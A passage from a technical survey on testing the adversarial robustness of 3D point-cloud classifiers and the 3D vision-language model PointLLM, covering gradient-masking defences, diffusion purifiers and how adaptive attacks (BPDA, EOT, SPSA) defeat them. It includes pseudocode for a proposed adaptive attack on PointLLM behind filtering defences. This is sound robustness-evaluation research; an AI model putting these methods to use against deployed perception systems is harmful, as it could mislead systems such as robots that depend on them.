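An attack on SRS needs gradients from more than one random draw. If SRS deletes half of a cloud of 8,192 points, each draw gives no gradient for about 4,096 of them. The chance that a given point is deleted in all $n$ draws is $2^{-n}$, so about 256 points still have no gradient after five draws, and about 8 after ten.

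The closest published test is on images and targets ME-Net, a defence that drops random pixels and reconstructs the picture from the rest. Tramèr and colleagues first attacked it with BPDA alone, which reduced accuracy to 35%. When they also averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step, accuracy fell to 15%. ME-Net's developers had restarted their own attack several times, but restarts don't help much if every step follows an unreliable gradient.

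The timing of the averaging also matters. Mixup Inference, another defence for images, blends each input with randomly chosen pictures. Its developers ran PGD several times and averaged the finished perturbations, which left the model with about 57% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in every gradient step, which lowered accuracy to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% the model had without the defence.

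The attack must also make new random draws at each step. In the original evaluation of a defence that randomly resizes and pads images, the attack was optimised against a small fixed set of patterns, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues found that this attack had overfitted to those patterns, and when they used EOT over the full range, accuracy fell to zero.

### Which tool removes which obstacle

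PointLLM's encoder has selection steps of its own, so an attack on the defended model has to deal with more than the filter.

| Operation | Where it occurs | Problem for the gradient | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard threshold | SOR | Ignores changes in which points survive | Fixed mask, recomputed at every step |
| Rounding | Defences that snap points to a grid | Zero almost everywhere | BPDA with the identity |
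| Random sampling | SRS | Differs between draws and is zero for deleted points | EOT |
| Farthest-point sampling | PointLLM's choice of patch centres | Ignores changes in which centres are chosen | Recompute the centres at every step; add EOT if the starting point is random |
| Nearest-neighbour indexing | SOR and PointLLM's patches | Ignores changes in which points are neighbours | Recompute the neighbours at every step |

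The way SOR is coded can block gradients that the mathematics allows. If an evaluator runs SOR in a library that doesn't track gradients and passes on a new array of points, gradients can't reach the original coordinates. To avoid this, the evaluator can have SOR return only the indices of the points it keeps, then select those points in the library that tracks gradients.

EOT also reduces the problem of abrupt patch changes. Each random deletion gives PointLLM somewhat different patch centres, so the average gradient reflects many ways of dividing the mug into patches instead of one.

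### A proposed test of PointLLM behind SOR and SRS

Nobody appears to have published an adaptive attack on PointLLM behind these filters, so the following design is a proposal and its numbers are starting points. The attack should be tested against SOR alone, SRS alone, and SOR followed by SRS. The pseudocode is for the last case, where $x$ is the original cloud, $\delta$ is the displacement, $\varepsilon$ is the $\ell_\infty$ budget, and a larger loss is better for the attacker.

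```
for each start (a random δ, then the static attack's δ):
    repeat 200 times:
        S = indices of the points SOR keeps in x + δ
        G = 0
        repeat 20 times:
            R = new random selection from S, as in SRS
            L = loss of PointLLM on the points R of x + δ
            G = G + gradient of L with respect to δ, R held fixed
        δ = clip(δ + step · sign(G), −ε, +ε)
        every 20 steps: try δ on 10 other draws, store the result
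choose the stored δ that fooled the system most often
score it on 50 new draws
```

In its forward pass, the attack should run both filters exactly as the defended system does. For SOR, two neighbours and a multiplier of 1.1 are a sensible default, since *Beyond Defenses* (2026) still uses these values, following earlier work. For SRS, an evaluator should test both deleting 500 points, the usual number according to Naderi and Bajić, and keeping each point with a probability of one half, as in the formula from Zhou and colleagues. If the system resamples or rescales the cloud after filtering, the forward pass should include those steps too.

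**Substitute gradient.** The fixed mask is enough to begin with. Tramèr and colleagues advise against extra loss terms unless a simpler attack fails. If many points get stuck outside SOR's threshold, the evaluator can subtract a small multiple of

$$\sum_i \max\big(0,\; d_i - (\bar d + \alpha\sigma)\big)$$

from the loss, which pulls those points back in. A separate run could do the opposite for chosen parts of the object, to make SOR delete them. Numerical precision needs attention as well. Sun and colleagues ran their Inflate3D experiments with 16-bit numbers, which can round very small gradients to zero. A coordinate with a zero gradient doesn't move under PGD, so 32-bit gradients are safer.

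Athalye and colleagues found ten random draws per step useful against one randomised image defence, and Tramèr and colleagues used 40 against ME-Net. Twenty draws per step is a compromise and requires 4,000 gradient computations per start, compared with 1,000 per object in the attack by Liu and Cheung. SOR alone needs only one draw per step, unless the encoder or the loading code makes random choices.

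The visual-token loss takes the least compute because it doesn't involve the language model. Without random deletions, the gradient of the cosine similarity is exactly zero at $\delta = 0$, because the two sets of tokens are identical and their similarity is at its maximum, so the attack needs a random start. With random deletions, PointLLM may sample different patches in each draw, so the 17th token may represent a handle before the attack and a rim after it. The loss could then improve without affecting the answer. Averaging the tokens into one vector before comparing them would avoid this problem but discard some detail.

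The caption loss measures the answer more directly but takes more compute. The evaluator should average it over several correct captions, so that the attack doesn't just change the wording. The evaluator can also target several wrong captions in turn and keep whichever works. Tramèr and colleagues found that targeted attacks are sometimes easier to formulate than untargeted ones, even when any wrong answer would do.

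For longer answers, the attack can use Inflate3D's dispersion and persistence losses. These take the most computation because they average over the words of an answer, which the model must generate first, and each random draw may produce a different answer. The evaluator could generate new answers every ten steps and reuse them in between.

An evaluator with enough resources should attack each object twice, once with the visual-token loss and once with the caption loss, and count the object as broken if either attack works. Athalye and colleagues recommend taking the best attack for each input because an attacker would do the same.

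**Projection to the budget.** The clipping step keeps every coordinate within $\varepsilon$ of its original value, including the coordinates of points that the filters delete. Runs at $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $0.1$ would match the limits suggested earlier. The step size would be one tenth of the limit, as in the PGD attacks on DUP-Net. The attack does not change the points' colours. One run can start from the static attack's result at the same budget, so that the adaptive attack can improve on it. The evaluator should also store that starting point as a candidate, in case later steps weaken the attack.

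The final draws must be new because choosing the candidate with the best score favours those that were lucky. Suppose 20 stored displacements each fool the system in half of all draws, and the evaluator tests each on ten draws. If the results are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that at least one displacement will succeed eight or more times. On fifty new draws, it would succeed about half the time. If PointLLM chooses its words at random, each draw should include a newly generated answer.

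The evaluator must also decide how often an attack has to work to count as a success. Athalye and colleagues sometimes required the model to be wrong ten times out of ten. This rule is strict, since a displacement that works in 90% of draws would pass it only 35% of the time. The average success rate over all draws is a better measure for a robot that scans an object once, while an attacker who can upload the same file repeatedly may need only one success. Reporting the number of successful draws for each object lets readers apply any of these rules.

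The unaltered object should go through the same 50 draws, to provide the clean baseline that the static tests lacked.

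## Do diffusion-based purifiers survive adaptive attacks?

The standard diffusion purifiers for images don't survive adaptive attacks. They kept more than 70% accuracy in early tests, but their accuracy fell as researchers computed better gradients, and it reached zero in a 2026 test. Nobody appears to have published equivalent attacks for point clouds. The best-known 3D purifier, PointDP, kept 74 to 79% accuracy against the attack its developers considered strongest, but that attack was probably weak.

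### How PointDP cleans a point cloud

A diffusion model learns to generate realistic shapes by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. A purifier uses only the last of these steps. It adds enough noise to the input to mask the attacker's changes, and the model then removes the noise. DiffPure applied this idea to images in 2022, and *PointDP* (Sun, Nie and colleagues, 2022) adapted it to point clouds.

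Let $x_a$ be the attacked cloud and $\beta_t$ the variance of the noise at step $t$. With $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ as the product of all $\alpha$ values up to step $t$, PointDP can jump straight to a chosen step $t^*$:

$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x_a + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

If $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ were 0.99, for example, every coordinate would shrink by 0.5% and receive noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A displacement of 0.05 would then be half the size of the typical noise. PointDP next denoises step by step:

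$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, z)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;\xi_t$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, and $\xi_t$ is fresh noise. The vector $z = e(x_a)$ is a compact description of the whole shape, which helps the network because point clouds lack the texture of images. An encoder computes $z$ from the attacked cloud before PointDP adds any noise, so the attacker can also influence the result through $z$.

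A purifier needs enough noise steps to remove the attack, but too many can turn a mug into some other plausible object. Sun, Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model with 200 steps and used only 10 for purification. Purification lowered accuracy on clean objects by about five percentage points on average.

### Why the gradient is hard to compute

An attacker can in principle backpropagate through a diffusion purifier, because it has no threshold like SOR's and each output point corresponds to one input point. *DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) explains why this is difficult in practice. DiffPure runs its denoising network hundreds of times, so the gradient has to pass through thousands of layers and can vanish or explode. Storing the intermediate results takes a lot of memory. DiffPure also adds fresh noise on each run, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.

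Kang and colleagues solved the memory problem by storing only the partly denoised image at each step. During backpropagation, their attack recomputes one step at a time and then discards that step's intermediate results, so memory use stayed almost constant even for 1,000 steps. Expectation over transformation (EOT) reduces the problem of randomness by averaging gradients over several random runs of the purifier.

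PointDP should be easier to attack than DiffPure because it has only ten denoising steps, and Kang and colleagues found that short diffusion processes make it easier for an attacker to compute gradients. They also report that an earlier group backpropagated directly through 14 steps on CIFAR-10. Each CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers, the same as a cloud of 1,024 points with three coordinates each.

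### PointDP's tests of its own defence

Sun, Nie and colleagues placed PointDP before six classifiers and attacked ModelNet40 objects of 1,024 points, scaled to fit a cube with sides of length 2. The table shows accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The static columns show attacks that targeted the classifier without the purifier. They list the other attacks as adaptive or black-box and tested them on 128 objects.

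| Classifier | No attack | PGD, static | PGD, adaptive | BPDA-PGD | NAttack (black-box) | AdvPC, static | AdvPC, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 86.8% | 78.1% | 80.8% | 77.1% | 75.2% | 69.7% | 69.9% |
| PointNet++ | 87.9% | 80.6% | 80.7% | 78.6% | 77.9% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| DGCNN | 86.9% | 80.3% | 82.9% | 79.2% | 74.4% | 79.1% | 79.4% |
| PCT | 87.0% | 77.2% | 82.5% | 76.1% | 78.0% | 79.4% | 79.8% |
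| CurveNet | 88.0% | 74.8% | 80.8% | 73.9% | 76.1% | 72.6% | 72.9% |
| PointMLP | 88.2% | 79.8% | 79.9% | 77.7% | 78.9% | 75.2% | 75.4% |

At this limit, BPDA-PGD produced the lowest accuracy only on PCT, although the paper calls it the strongest adaptive attack. PointNet's accuracy was 69.9% under AdvPC and 77.1% under BPDA-PGD. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, BPDA-PGD was the strongest attack on every classifier except PointNet. Each of these accuracies was measured on 128 objects, so its margin of error is about seven percentage points.

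AdvPC is an attack designed to transfer between classifiers. It alters a point cloud so that the cloud still fools the classifier after passing through an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds its input. This could explain its success against purifiers, which also rebuild the cloud.

The adaptive table doesn't show what AdvPC targeted. The paper describes an adaptive attack that pushes $z$ away from its value for the clean object, and *Improving Adversarial Robustness for 3D Point Cloud Recognition at Test-Time* (2024) reports using PGD and AdvPC in this way against PointDP. The adaptive AdvPC results probably come from the same kind of attack. But they differ from the static results by at most 0.4 points on every classifier, so knowing about the purifier didn't help the attacker. If AdvPC targeted only the classifier in both tests, a static attack beat every adaptive attack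 on PointNet. Either way, PointNet's robust accuracy behind PointDP is at most about 70%.

The PGD results also suggest that the adaptive attacks were weak. The version listed as adaptive reduced accuracy less than static PGD did on all six classifiers, and BPDA-PGD reduced it by only one or two points more than static PGD. DUP-Net's accuracy fell to zero once the attack included the defence.

One possible reason is an incomplete gradient. Changing $x_a$ affects PointDP's output both through the noisy cloud and through $z$, so for a loss $L$ and fixed random draws the full gradient has two terms:

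$$\frac{dL}{dx_a} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t^*}} + \left(\frac{\partial e}{\partial x_a}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

The published formula for BPDA-PGD computes only $\partial L/\partial x_{t^*}$, and the latent-feature attack does not use the classifier. If the code follows these formulas, neither attack used the full gradient.

Sun, Nie and colleagues acknowledge that PointDP, like almost all purifiers, depends on gradient masking. They argue that masking can still be a good defence if it is "sophisticated enough", because BPDA and EOT can't easily model so much randomness, though they say they can't rule out stronger future attacks. Their argument is reasonable against an attacker with little computing power. But the protection lasts only until someone finds a better way to compute the gradient, and some attacks don't need the gradient.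 NAttack, which only queries the model, beat BPDA-PGD on three of the six classifiers.

### Ada3Diff and PCLD

A fixed number of noise steps suits some attacks better than others, so *Ada3Diff* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) sets the number for each point cloud. It fits a plane to the neighbourhood of every point and measures the point's distance from that plane. The average distance estimates how distorted the cloud is and determines whether it gets a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the maximum of 20 steps. The method runs this whole procedure four times.

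An attacker could exploit this estimate. Points that stay close to their local planes make the cloud look undistorted, so Ada3Diff adds less noise.

Zhang and colleagues report one adaptive test, which used BPDA with the identity function as a substitute for the purifier. After 100 gradient steps, the accuracy of the classifier CurveNet was 72.8% with Ada3Diff, 32.0% with IF-Defense, 22.6% with DUP-Net and 15.5% with SOR. The DUP-Net figure suggests that the attack was weak, because Sun, Koenig and colleagues had already reduced PointNet's accuracy with DUP-Net to 0% at a perturbation limit of 0.075, while Zhang and colleagues generally allowed 0.18. The classifiers and scaling differ between the two studies, but the test still can't establish that Ada3Diff would keep accuracy at 72.8% against a stronger attack.

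PCLD (Gülşen, Cengiz and colleagues, 2024) purifies the input and the classifier's internal features after each layer. The paper reports no attack that includes the purifier. It also used a grid search to choose the number of noise steps for each combination of classifier and attack. For PointNet, PCLD used 70 steps on the input when the attack had deleted points and 15 when C&W had moved them. A defender doesn't know which attack is coming and has to choose one setting for all of them.

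Gülşen and colleagues' comparison also makes PointDP look less reliable. With PointNet under an $\ell_2$ version of PGD, PointDP kept only 33.7%, while IF-Defense kept 78.3%. PointDP had kept 80.1% in the static test by Sun, Nie and colleagues. Gülşen and colleagues don't state the attack's budget, which may explain much of the gap between the two PointDP results. But the ranking of the two defences also reversed, since Sun, Nie and colleagues had found PointDP 12.6% better than IF-Defense on average.

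### What happened to the same idea for images

DiffPure's developers computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards through the diffusion process, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate process that removes the same amount of noise in few enough steps for ordinary backpropagation. DiffPure's accuracy under attack fell from 74.4% to 46.8%, although the surrogate's gradient is also an approximation.

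This result matters for PointDP because its "BPDA-PGD" attack is actually an adjoint attack that uses a formula from DiffPure. Ordinary BPDA, which Zhang and colleagues used on Ada3Diff, did no better in Lee and Kim's tests. It left DiffPure at 81.5% accuracy and GDMP, which uses the original input to guide each denoising step, at 75.6%. More direct gradients reduced these figures to 46.8% and 24.1%.

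Kang and colleagues independently reached almost the same result for DiffPure, whose accuracy fell from 70.6% to 46.9% under their DiffAttack. DiffAttack combines their memory-saving gradient computation with an extra loss that pushes each partly denoised image away from the noisy image at the same step. This loss gives the attack a signal at intermediate steps, where the gradient of the classification loss may have weakened.

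*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found errors in earlier code for computing gradients through diffusion purifiers. In some programs, rounding could make the backward pass call the denoising network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. Others ignored the gradient through the guidance that purifiers like GDMP take from the original input. Many also averaged too few random draws.

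Kassis and colleagues also changed how success is measured. Earlier tests had usually purified the finished adversarial image only once, which gives little evidence of how often the image fools the classifier. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, had already warned that this understates the risk from an attacker who can submit the same input repeatedly. Kassis and colleagues purified each image ten times. They first counted an image as robust only if the classifier was right every time, and then also tried a majority vote. The table shows how DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 depends on the gradient and the counting rule. In all rows except the last, the change to each colour value is limited to 8/255.

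| Evaluation | Gradient | Counting rule | DiffPure's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim | Adjoint | One purification | 74.4% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate process | One purification | 46.8% |
| Kang and colleagues | Exact, with extra loss | One purification | 46.9% |
| Kassis and colleagues | BPDA | All ten correct | 32.8% |
| Kassis and colleagues | BPDA | Majority of ten | 72.3% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected | All ten correct | 17.2% |
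| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected | Majority of ten | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, low-frequency attack | Corrected | Majority of 128 | 3.1% |

Under majority voting, correcting the gradients alone lowered accuracy from 72.3% to 39.5%. Special losses added little. When Kassis and colleagues gave DiffAttack and DiffHammer the corrected gradients, neither clearly outperformed the standard attack, and DiffHammer did worse than it against GDMP. Evaluators of 3D purifiers should therefore make sure the gradient is correct before designing a new loss.

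The remaining 39.5% seems to come mostly from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) tests purifiers against an attacker who knows the random draws. It concludes that the purifiers protect a model by evading the attack's direction and have little ability to remove the perturbation.

The low-frequency attack overcomes this by changing groups of neighbouring pixels together, which random noise hides less well. It spreads the changes with learned filters and limits perceptual distance to 0.05 instead of limiting the change to each colour value. Under the majority vote, it reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.1% for ten combinations of purifier, dataset and classifier. These results show that the purifiers fail against changes people are unlikely to notice, but not that accuracy falls to zero under the original 8/255 limit.

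### TARO's claim to withstand DiffBreak

In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) ran this low-frequency attack on two standard diffusion purifiers, including a version of DiffPure, and measured 0.0% accuracy for both. Their own purifier kept 90.1% accuracy.

TARO repeatedly adjusts the image itself instead of running one denoising sequence. At each iteration, it adds a small and a large amount of noise to the current image and denoises both versions. The result from the small amount, $u_f$, keeps fine details, while the result from the large amount, $u_c$, removes more of the attack. TARO then moves the image towards

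$$u_\gamma = u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c)$$

where $\gamma$ controls how much detail comes back. The version that scored 90.1%, TARO-2-AA, also uses a second network trained on perturbations from known attacks.

The test covered only 64 images, with three trials, 100 attack steps and 20 random draws per step. Wesego and Rooshenas give no result for plain TARO-2 under this attack, so the second network may provide much of the protection.

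It is also unclear whether the attack used the full gradient. TARO's main tests use a single step to approximate the gradient through its repeated adjustments. When a stricter test on 128 images followed the gradient through the whole process, plain TARO-2 fell to 71.1%, from 88.3% in the main test, while TARO-2-AA kept 87.5%. But the stricter test used AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks that Lee and Kim found weaker against diffusion purifiers than PGD with EOT. A full-gradient PGD attack on TARO-2-AA would therefore be a more convincing test.

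CLIPure, another purifier that adjusts its input repeatedly, had a reported accuracy of 91.1%, but Wesego and Rooshenas themselves found that this fell to 0.0% when they kept the gradient through its adjustments. They report more checks than most developers of purifiers do, so TARO-2-AA may be more robust, but the evidence isn't strong enough yet to treat it as an exception.

### What carries over to point clouds

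Kassis and colleagues tested only images, but they expect the same weakness in purifiers for speech and video because their argument depends on the diffusion process, not the type of data. The argument should apply to point clouds too. The main evidence for PointDP and Ada3Diff comes from adjoint and BPDA attacks, which overestimated DiffPure's robustness. PointDP's shape description $z$ also resembles the guidance in some image purifiers, where missing gradients had a large effect. MimicDiffusion, which uses the input only as guidance, fell from a reported 92.7% to 2.7% once Kassis and colleagues included the guidance gradient and required every purification to succeed.

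The image results don't predict how far PointDP's accuracy would fall. An 8/255 limit on colour changes has no equivalent in distances between points, and the low-frequency attack depends on a pixel grid and a perceptual measure made for images.

The idea behind the low-frequency attack does carry over to 3D, where the attacker can move neighbouring points together. Suppose the purifier adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each point, and the attack shifts 25 neighbours by 0.05 in the same direction. The noise hides the movement of any one point, but its average over the 25 points has a standard deviation of only $0.1/\sqrt{25} = 0.02$. The denoiser can therefore still detect the shift of the whole patch and may preserve it as part of the shape.

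Moving points smoothly is probably not enough on its own to defeat a diffusion-based purifier. AOF, which concentrates its attack on the low frequencies of a point cloud, left Ada3Diff with 85.4% accuracy in a static test. The image attack succeeded by combining smooth changes with accurate gradients through the purifier, and no published test of PointDP, Ada3Diff or PCLD appears to have combined the two.

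Neither of the two studies that attacked 3D VLMs included a diffusion purifier. To use PointDP with PointLLM, researchers would have to adapt it from 1,024 uncoloured points to 8,192 coloured ones. If the purifier copied the colours unchanged, any attack on them would reach PointLLM intact. Researchers would also need to measure how purification affects captions of unattacked objects, because denoising might preserve enough of a mug for a classifier to recognise it but remove details that PointLLM would otherwise describe.

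The adaptive attack looks computationally feasible. An evaluator could take the attack proposed in the previous section, replace SOR and SRS with the ten-step purifier, and include both terms of the purifier's gradient. With 20 random draws and 200 updates, each start would need 40,000 forward and backward passes through the denoising network. The visual-token loss would add 4,000 passes through PointLLM's encoder and projector, but none through the language model.

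## How can an evaluator tell that an attack was too weak?

An attack is too weak if it misses changes within the budget that would fool the model. An evaluator can detect this indirectly by comparing the attack with methods that should do no better, or by giving it a task that certainly has a solution. The first check showed that PGD was too weak against some 3D classifiers, which kept more than half of their accuracy under PGD but failed almost completely against a search that uses no gradients. The second casts doubt on the claim that 3D VLMs resist targeted attacks, which depends partly on an attack that reached its goal on less than a quarter of objects even with no distortion limit.

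### Four warning signs

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) collects most of the standard checks. One is that a gradient-free attack should not beat a gradient attack. An attacker with full access to the model can do everything that an attacker without it can, so if the gradient-free attack does better, the gradients are probably misleading. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing the attacks input by input, since similar averages can hide inputs that only the gradient-free attack breaks. They also suggest a cruder check, which is to try a few hundred thousand random changes on about a hundred inputs.

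A failed gradient-free attack is less informative, especially if the defence makes random choices. These attacks compare the model's outputs before and after small changes to the input, and randomness can hide the difference. Attacks computed on a different model are not a good substitute either. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best of these typically succeed less than half the time, and *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Point Sets* (2019) reports that few point clouds from a basic gradient attack fooled other classifiers.

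An attack with no distortion limit should succeed almost every time, because the attacker can replace the input with an object of another class, so failure suggests that the attack is too weak. Tramèr and colleagues used this check on a speech-recognition defence that flags a recording if the transcription of its first part doesn't match the start of the full transcription. The developers' attack had no distortion limit but sometimes failed. Tramèr and colleagues rebuilt the attack and succeeded every time, with a median distortion of 46 on a scale of 65,536, compared with 41 for the undefended system.

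A very large fixed limit can serve the same purpose. One image defence, which combines several networks through an error-correcting code, kept nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image solid grey. A chain of logarithms in the defence made the gradients numerically unstable, although its developers had cited the fall in accuracy as the limit grew as evidence that it did not mask gradients. When Tramèr and colleagues removed the logarithms and tried several targets and starting points for each image, accuracy at a limit of 0.031 fell below 5%, from a reported 57%.

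If more steps or restarts keep raising the success rate, the attack stopped too early. Another defence, a group of networks trained to disagree, had a reported accuracy of 48% after attacks of ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues tripled the step size, which cut accuracy to 26%. Accuracy fell to 20% with 50 steps and 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference. Three attempts per image brought it to 7%. They then used a different attack, which starts from a heavily distorted, misclassified image and moves back towards the original. Repeating it a few times reduced accuracy to 0%, so an attack can miss vulnerable inputs even after it has stopped improving.

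An adaptive attack should usually do much better than a static one, and it should never do worse, because the attacker can always fall back on the static attack. Against Mixup Inference, the defence that blends images, the static attack left 63.4% accuracy, not much more than the developers' adaptive attack did. The small gap was a sign that the adaptive attack was weak, and the stronger one described earlier confirmed this. The PGD attack listed as adaptive in PointDP's tests may also have been too weak, since it did less damage than the static one.

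When one of these signs appears, it helps to simplify the system until the attack works. With PointLLM behind SRS, for example, the evaluator could delete the same points every time. If the attack still fails, the attack itself is probably at fault. Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, automated part of this work with six indicators that detect problems in the optimisation of a gradient attack, but an attack can pass all these checks and still be weak.

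### Adversarial training that stopped only gradient attacks

Adversarial training attacks a model during training and teaches it to classify the altered inputs correctly. It is one of the few image defences that have remained effective over time. Sun, Nie and colleagues tested it on three point-cloud classifiers, using ModelNet40 and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.05. The table shows the classifiers' accuracy. AutoAttack here means a refined version of PGD, while SPSA and NAttack use no gradients.

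| Classifier | No attack | PGD | AutoAttack | SPSA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 87.8% | 52.1% | 40.5% | 56.7% | 55.1% |
| DGCNN | 90.6% | 67.4% | 56.4% | 7.8% | 5.4% |
| PCT | 89.7% | 51.3% | 47.2% | 11.4% | 6.5% |

DGCNN looks like the most robust of the three models under PGD, but it is the least robust under both gradient-free attacks. An evaluator who had run only PGD and AutoAttack would have overestimated its robust accuracy by at least 51 percentage points. On PointNet, the gradient attacks do more damage than the gradient-free ones, as expected.

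Sun, Nie and colleagues attribute the difference to nearest-neighbour layers. DGCNN and PCT use them heavily, while PointNet processes each point separately and then combines the results by max pooling. This is plausible, but the three networks also differ in other ways. A cleaner test would compare DGCNN with a version of it that keeps the original object's neighbour lists even when the points move.

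They also argue that adversarial training doesn't suit networks that use farthest-point sampling. Because the sampling involves randomness, training either fails to converge or overfits to one random seed. PointLLM's encoder also uses farthest-point sampling, so adversarial training may have the same problem there.

### How neighbour lists hide useful directions

In simplified form, a nearest-neighbour layer computes a new feature for point $i$ as

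$$h_i' = \max_{j \in N_k(i)} \phi(h_i, h_j)$$

where $h_i$ and $h_j$ are the current features, $\phi$ is a small network and $N_k(i)$ lists the $k$ nearest neighbours. To find these neighbours, the code calls a top-k function, which returns both the smallest distances and the indices of the corresponding points. It keeps the indices and discards the distances. Backpropagation therefore runs through the features of the chosen neighbours but not through the distances that determined the choice.

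Suppose a layer gives a point at position 0 the feature value of its nearest neighbour. Point A, at 1.00, has a value of 2, and point B, at 1.02, has a value of −5, so the layer returns 2. An attacker who wants a lower output could get −5 by moving B 0.03 closer. But if the feature values don't change with position, the gradient of the output with respect to each neighbour's position is zero, and PGD won't move either point.

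SPSA estimates a direction from the model's outputs instead. It draws a random vector $v_i$ whose entries are all 1 or −1, and compares the loss on both sides of the current input:

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{L(x+cv_i)-L(x-cv_i)}{2c}\,v_i$$

In the example, let $L$ be the layer's output and $c$ be 0.05. If A and B move in the same direction, A stays nearer and $L$ doesn't change. If they move in opposite directions, B becomes the nearest neighbour in one of the two perturbed inputs, and $L$ differs by 7 between them. Averaged over the four possible vectors, the estimate is −35 for A and +35 for B. These signs correctly indicate that moving A away and B closer lowers $L$.

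Tramèr and colleagues studied the same effect in k-Winners-Take-All, an image defence that masks gradients on purpose. Each layer keeps its $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. The loss stayed roughly constant over tiny regions and then jumped, and 400 steps of PGD found adversarial images seemingly by chance. When the researchers estimated an average direction from 20,000 random perturbations at every step, the accuracy of the adversarially trained version fell from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

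Nearest-neighbour layers don't stop gradient attacks by themselves. In tests by Chen and colleagues, all ten attacks fooled undefended DGCNN and PCT on at least 99.4% of ModelNet40 objects, though with a larger $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.16. But PGD mostly finds changes that work without regrouping the points, so a network trained against PGD may withstand those changes but remain vulnerable to regrouping. Carlini and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting when evaluators train and test with the same attack.

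One result for an undefended model also looks suspicious. Sun, Nie and colleagues found that DGCNN kept 64% accuracy under PGD with an $\ell_2$ limit of 1.25, and suggested that its changing neighbour lists discard outlying points. But the best attack from Chen and colleagues fooled DGCNN on every ModelNet40 object with an average $\ell_2$ change of only 0.30. Sun, Nie and colleagues used a cube with sides of length 2, so if Chen and colleagues used one with sides of length 1, their average becomes about 0.59 on the larger scale. That is less than half the limit, so more than half of the altered objects must have stayed within it. Although the two groups trained their own copies of DGCNN, the 64% probably reflects a weak attack.

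PointLLM's encoder groups the points into patches only once, before its transformer layers, and nobody has trained it against PGD. Gradient masking may therefore be milder in PointLLM than in the adversarially trained DGCNN. Untargeted attacks on PointLLM have high success rates, which suggests that its gradients are useful for making the answer wrong. But producing one particular answer may require many points to change patches, and the gradients don't account for those changes.

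### Do 3D VLMs really resist targeted attacks?

To find out why their targeted attacks usually failed, Liu and Cheung ran the caption attack on the points with no distortion limit, and then let it change the encoder's output directly. The table shows how often the model named the chosen category. The first column of results comes from a version that limits the size of the changes but doesn't smooth them.

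| Model and dataset | Points, limited | Points, unlimited | Encoder output |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointLLM, ModelNet40 | 15.6% | 16.0% | 48.9% |
| PointLLM, Objaverse | 18.8% | 20.4% | 76.9% |
| GPT4Point, ModelNet40 | 18.1% | 20.2% | 67.6% |
| GPT4Point, Objaverse | 21.7% | 23.9% | 84.5% |

Liu and Cheung take the gap between the last two columns as evidence that the encoder's irregular feature space is the main obstacle. They also infer that smoothing restricts a targeted attack more than the size limit does, because removing that limit adds so little.

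But an attacker with no limit could turn the mug into the target object. Both clouds have 8,192 points, so the displacement

$$\delta = x_{\text{tar}} - x$$

moves every point of the mug to a point of the chair. The attack then succeeds whenever the model recognises the chair. ModelNet40's shapes have no colours, so the copy would be exact. On Objaverse, it would keep the mug's colours unless the attacker could change those too.

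A competent unlimited attack should therefore succeed at least about as often as the model recognises the unaltered target objects. The attacker could do better still by choosing a chair that the model is known to recognise. A model that recognised fewer than a quarter of unaltered objects would be of little use, so success rates of 16 to 24% almost certainly mean that the optimisation failed. The small gain from removing the limit also suggests this, because an optimisation that can't reach the chair benefits little from being allowed larger changes.

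Attacks on the encoder's output are also hard to compare with attacks on the points. PointLLM's encoder outputs 513 × 384 = 196,992 numbers, about eight times as many as the 24,576 point coordinates. An attacker who changes these numbers directly has more freedom and can create combinations that no point cloud would produce. Some of the gap between the two results could come from this freedom rather than from an irregular encoder.

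The irregular feature space could itself make the optimisation fail. This would be a form of gradient masking, and it would protect the model only until someone found a better search method. It may still be true that very few small changes lead to a chosen answer, but an attack that fails even with no limit on the size of the change can't establish this.

Results for classifiers are also evidence against the idea that 3D models generally resist attacks. *Extending Adversarial Attacks and Defenses to Deep 3D Point Cloud Classifiers* (2019) reports that targeted gradient attacks on PointNet succeeded 79.6% of the time, averaged over all pairs of classes. PointNet has no nearest-neighbour layers and only chooses from a fixed list of classes, so this result doesn't show that PointLLM is equally vulnerable.

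### Experiments that would separate the two explanations

The easiest experiment is to submit a copy of the target object to the model. This needs no optimisation, and an unlimited attack should do at least as well.

The evaluator can then work backwards from the target. After pairing each mug point with a chair point so that the total distance is small, the evaluator blends the two clouds:

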